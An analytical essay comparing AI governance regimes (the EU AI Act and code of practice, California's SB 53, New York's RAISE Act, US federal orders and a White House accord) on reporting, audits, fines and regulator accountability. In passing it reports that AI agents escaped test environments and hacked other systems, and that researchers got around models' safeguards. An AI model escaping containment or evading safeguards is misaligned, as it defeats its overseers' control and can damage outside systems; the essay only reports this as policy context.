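The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act states these duties briefly and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, supplies the detail until European standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

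Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for the Commission's AI Office. About 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on three drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave developers privileged access.

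The workshops were practical because developers knew best whether a proposed test was feasible. But the workshops also let companies argue for weaker rules without critics present. The third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess. The final code requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Each company decides through its own analysis whether to add other risks, such as discrimination.

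But the developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not capture the drafting, although refusing can also be a tactic for winning concessions later.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. For their riskiest models they must send the AI Office a framework describing how they manage the risks, and a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it. The first report of an incident is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to people's health.

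Signatories must also have outside evaluators test a model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and the company must not control their conclusions. The AI Office will have to decide what counts as dependence.

All these duties fall on the companies. The code doesn't oblige the AI Office to comment on what it receives, so a developer could file a long report on a model's risks and get no response. Signatories do meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. A developer can learn there how officials interpret a vague clause, but it may not learn what they think of its own model.

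The code can be improved with experience more easily than the EU's certification scheme. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, and the office also receives the incident reports. If three companies report that the same kind of test missed the same kind of fault, its officials can ask for a better test. Under the certification scheme, notified bodies have no duty to pass on such lessons.

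### Talking to a regulator that can fine

During the code's first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone. It promised to work with signatories that hadn't yet met all their commitments and to treat them as acting in good faith. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

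A developer facing a fine has stronger rights than Articles 91 to 94 provide. The Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding, which is the closest the Act comes to letting a developer correct a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Appealing is therefore risky for a developer with a weak case, which makes appeals less useful for wearing down the regulator.

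The court is a much weaker check on leniency. If the AI Office misreads a report and overlooks a dangerous model, the developer won't complain, and outsiders can rarely bring such a case before the EU's judges. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, but the AI Office is part of the Commission.

The Commission has tried to raise the payoff from complying in the repeated game. It has said that it will judge signatories mainly by whether they follow the code, and that other companies may get more requests for information. It must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

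The same office advises companies and investigates them, which makes it risky for them to speak frankly. Suppose an engineer mentions on an informal call that a monitoring tool failed for a day. The official could help fix the tool or open a case, and the Act gives the company no immunity for what it volunteers. If a frank remark leads to a large fine for one company, other companies will bring lawyers to their calls.

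The AI Office could publish a policy on how it treats faults that companies report promptly. It could also separate the staff who answer technical questions from the investigators who prepare fines, but the investigators would then know less about the companies. A published policy seems better because it keeps that knowledge in one place and a company can hold the Commission to it in court.

The first serious test may come soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was already asking the two companies how they contain and test their models. If both reports are right, the Commission's talks with the companies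 came before its plan for formal investigations and didn't prevent it.

Both companies signed the code and made their incidents public. If the Commission fines them as heavily as if they had hidden the incidents, other developers will disclose less. If it does nothing, other developers may conclude that announcing an incident is enough. The Commission could avoid both mistakes by penalising poor containment but reducing the fine for prompt disclosure.

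Another obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. If the courts agreed, the EU would have little power over the most capable models during the months when only their developers use them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They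 don't have to use outside evaluators, because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover the period before release, when the EU's exemption may apply. The public can also report incidents, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

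Developers get almost nothing back from the Office of Emergency Services. The office mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 doesn't require it to test models or respond to what developers send. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year. A developer could learn from a rival's accident this way, but perhaps a year late and without the technical details needed to check its own systems.

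If a developer breaks the law or its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer then has a full chance to contest the accusation before a judge. But $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. The fine alone would not deter a developer from breaking the rules if it expected a fault to delay a profitable release.

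*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 on the grounds that it may do more to inform later laws than to change what developers do now. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the developers claim.

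So far California relies much more on trust than on verification. A state official can compare a company's report with its framework, but has no testing staff to check whether the report is true. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. An obvious first step is to broaden the law's narrow definition of an incident, which left out the breach of Hugging Face. Singer and colleagues also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would make the confidential summaries of internal use more important than the reports on public releases.

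They argue that California's early choices will shape how it manages these risks for years. The state has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. A company can hardly violate a vague framework, so the Attorney General will have little to enforce. But if frameworks are very detailed, a company that fears being sued over every promise will promise less.

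SB 53 has a modest procedure for revision. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those definitions determine who has to report, but not what they have to report or what good safety practice is. The legislature would have to learn those things from the incident summaries, published frameworks and outside research.

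Some people who advised California on this have since joined the organisations involved. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and the Office of Emergency Services badly needs the expertise. But the next round of advice will come from the same small group, so California should ask its advisers to disclose job offers as well as current employers.

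### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

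The more important difference is that the RAISE Act sends reports to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess developers, collect fees from them and publish an annual report. It can also issue regulations, so it could respond to a series of similar incidents with a new reporting rule, whereas California would usually need a new law.

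The department's experience with banks could help the office ask better questions, but the RAISE Act doesn't give it a team of examiners inside each developer or guarantee that developers will receive useful advice. Much will depend on whom the office hires and whether it discusses reports with developers or simply files them.

According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The White House opposes all these state laws. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump signed an order in December 2025 against the costs of "varying State laws". A developer that expects the federal government to override its state overseer has less reason to build trust with that overseer.

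### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

The main federal testing scheme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary and relies on a classified threshold for hacking ability. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI laws, says the order also includes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. A clearinghouse could pass warnings between developers, government agencies and the companies whose software has flaws. That would be useful, but it would not give anyone a way to challenge the government's tests.

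The voluntary framework that puts the order into practice was still confidential in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates urged Trump to publish it and develop it openly. Their request was reasonable, because the government's good reasons for hiding the test questions don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long the decision takes and how a developer can object.

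Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a developer gets its results back or has any right of reply. Companies in the scheme may know, but a smaller developer deciding whether to join would have to rely on what they say. The public also can't tell whether two companies with similar models get similar treatment.

The government can also act outside the voluntary scheme. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reports in its newsletter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. The controls required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own staff. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls by 30 June, and Anthropic restored most access the next day.

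The reason was reportedly that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards, which eventually came to the attention of the White House. If so, an outside finding led to very fast action. But American law exempts export controls from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review, so Anthropic had nothing comparable to the ten working days that Article 94 of the AI Act gives a developer to respond. Amazon is also both a rival of Anthropic and one of its largest investors, so it is hard to guess which way any bias would have run. An independent check of the finding would have been valuable whether or not the controls were justified.

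A scheme is less voluntary when the government can do this to a company that declines to join, or that joins and then disagrees with a result. Developers may cooperate readily under such pressure, but they will also be careful about criticising the officials who apply it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

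1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are working.
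4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump told journalists it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law. Companies varied widely in how well they kept the voluntary White House commitments of 2023, so Amodei's description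 is the safer one.

The accord should improve the flow of information within each company. A board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about a fault. But the committee's independence may be limited. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Under the four layers, the auditor's report also stays inside the company, so a regulator or customer will learn what the auditor found only if the company chooses to share it.

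The accord is vaguest about the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the commitment by hiring a team of experts and giving them months of access, or by hiring the consultants who designed its controls to check a small part of their own work. The accord also provides no way to settle the matter if a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow the audit after the auditor has found something.

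Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but the gaps she describes are real. Her remedies leave out the main lesson from Gujarat, that a company shouldn't choose and pay its own auditor. Under the accord, each developer picks its auditor and can replace it.

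Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have already agreed, under the EU's code, to use evaluators that don't depend on them financially. As a partial solution, they could apply the same test to the auditors they hire under the accord and publish the contract terms. This would require little of them, and it would show which companies had hired an auditor they couldn't easily control.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. SpaceX, which owns xAI, represented Musk's side. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce the internal controls. They committed to minimum internal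 standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

This order is odd because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They may have to help write those standards, and any auditor that does will later be checking its own work. The companies also have only four weeks to find auditors, and they will all be searching at once in a field with very few qualified ones. Some companies will probably sign a contract with a large accounting or cybersecurity firm and work out the details afterwards.

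The timetable also doesn't require any results. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it limited access in spring and have no report by the end of 2027 without missing a deadline. The task force could fix this at its next meeting by asking for a date for the first report and a public summary of what the auditor was allowed to see.

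The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the rules can change as the companies learn. But the accord gives auditors, independent researchers and the public no stated role in those meetings. The six companies have a great deal of information but very little outside accountability, because they set their own standards, choose their own auditors and receive the reports themselves.

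### Exchange without accountability

The regimes that give developers the most useful technical findings mostly don't hold the overseer accountable. CAISI's testing agreements have led developers to fix specific faults within days, yet no outside body inspects CAISI's work. The European Commission must defend its fines in court, but the AI Office doesn't have to tell a developer's engineers what is wrong with a model.

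This is partly because informality helps engineers talk freely, while a decision that has to hold up in court needs lawyers and a written record. One regime could still combine CAISI's kind of feedback with the courts' power to overrule the regulator. To do this, the Commission could routinely send developers the technical findings from its evaluations of their models, and reserve fines for companies that ignored serious findings or hid evidence.

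In the table, "unclear" means that the relevant rules are confidential or that the overseer hasn't started work.

| Regime | Findings return to the developer | The developer can contest a finding before it takes effect | The overseer answers for its work | Rules change with what both sides learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules and code of practice | Partly. The Commission must explain its orders and fines, but the AI Office need not comment on risk reports | Yes. The Commission must hear the developer before a fine and, except in urgent cases, before other measures | Yes. Courts can overturn its decisions, though they seldom hear about its failures to act | Partly. The AI Office must encourage reviews of the code, but no fixed procedure turns incident reports into new rules |
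| California's SB 53 | No. The state need not respond to reports, and its yearly summary will be anonymised | Yes. The Attorney General has to win in court to collect a penalty | Partly. Judges check the penalties, but nobody checks how the emergency office handles reports | Partly. A state department will recommend new definitions each year, and lawmakers decide |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Unclear. The new office will assess developers, but may or may not advise them | Yes. The state has to go to court for the main penalties | Partly. Judges check the penalties, and the office must publish an annual report | Partly. The office can issue regulations, but need not base them on incidents |
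| June 2026 order and framework | Unclear. The framework was still confidential in September | Unclear, for the same reason | No. The director of the National Security Agency sets the hacking threshold and decides which models meet it | Unclear. Outsiders can't see the rules or how they change |
| White House accord | Yes. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board | No. The accord has no procedure for disputes, and the developer can replace the auditor | No. Nobody accredits or inspects the auditors | Partly. The companies meet to set standards, but auditors and the public have no stated role |
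| CAISI testing agreements | Yes. Testers report faults directly to the developer's engineers | Partly. The two sides can discuss a finding, and the developer decides whether to act on it | No. Congress can question the Commerce Department, but no outside body inspects the tests | Partly. CAISI has revised draft guidance after public comments, but the guidance is voluntary |
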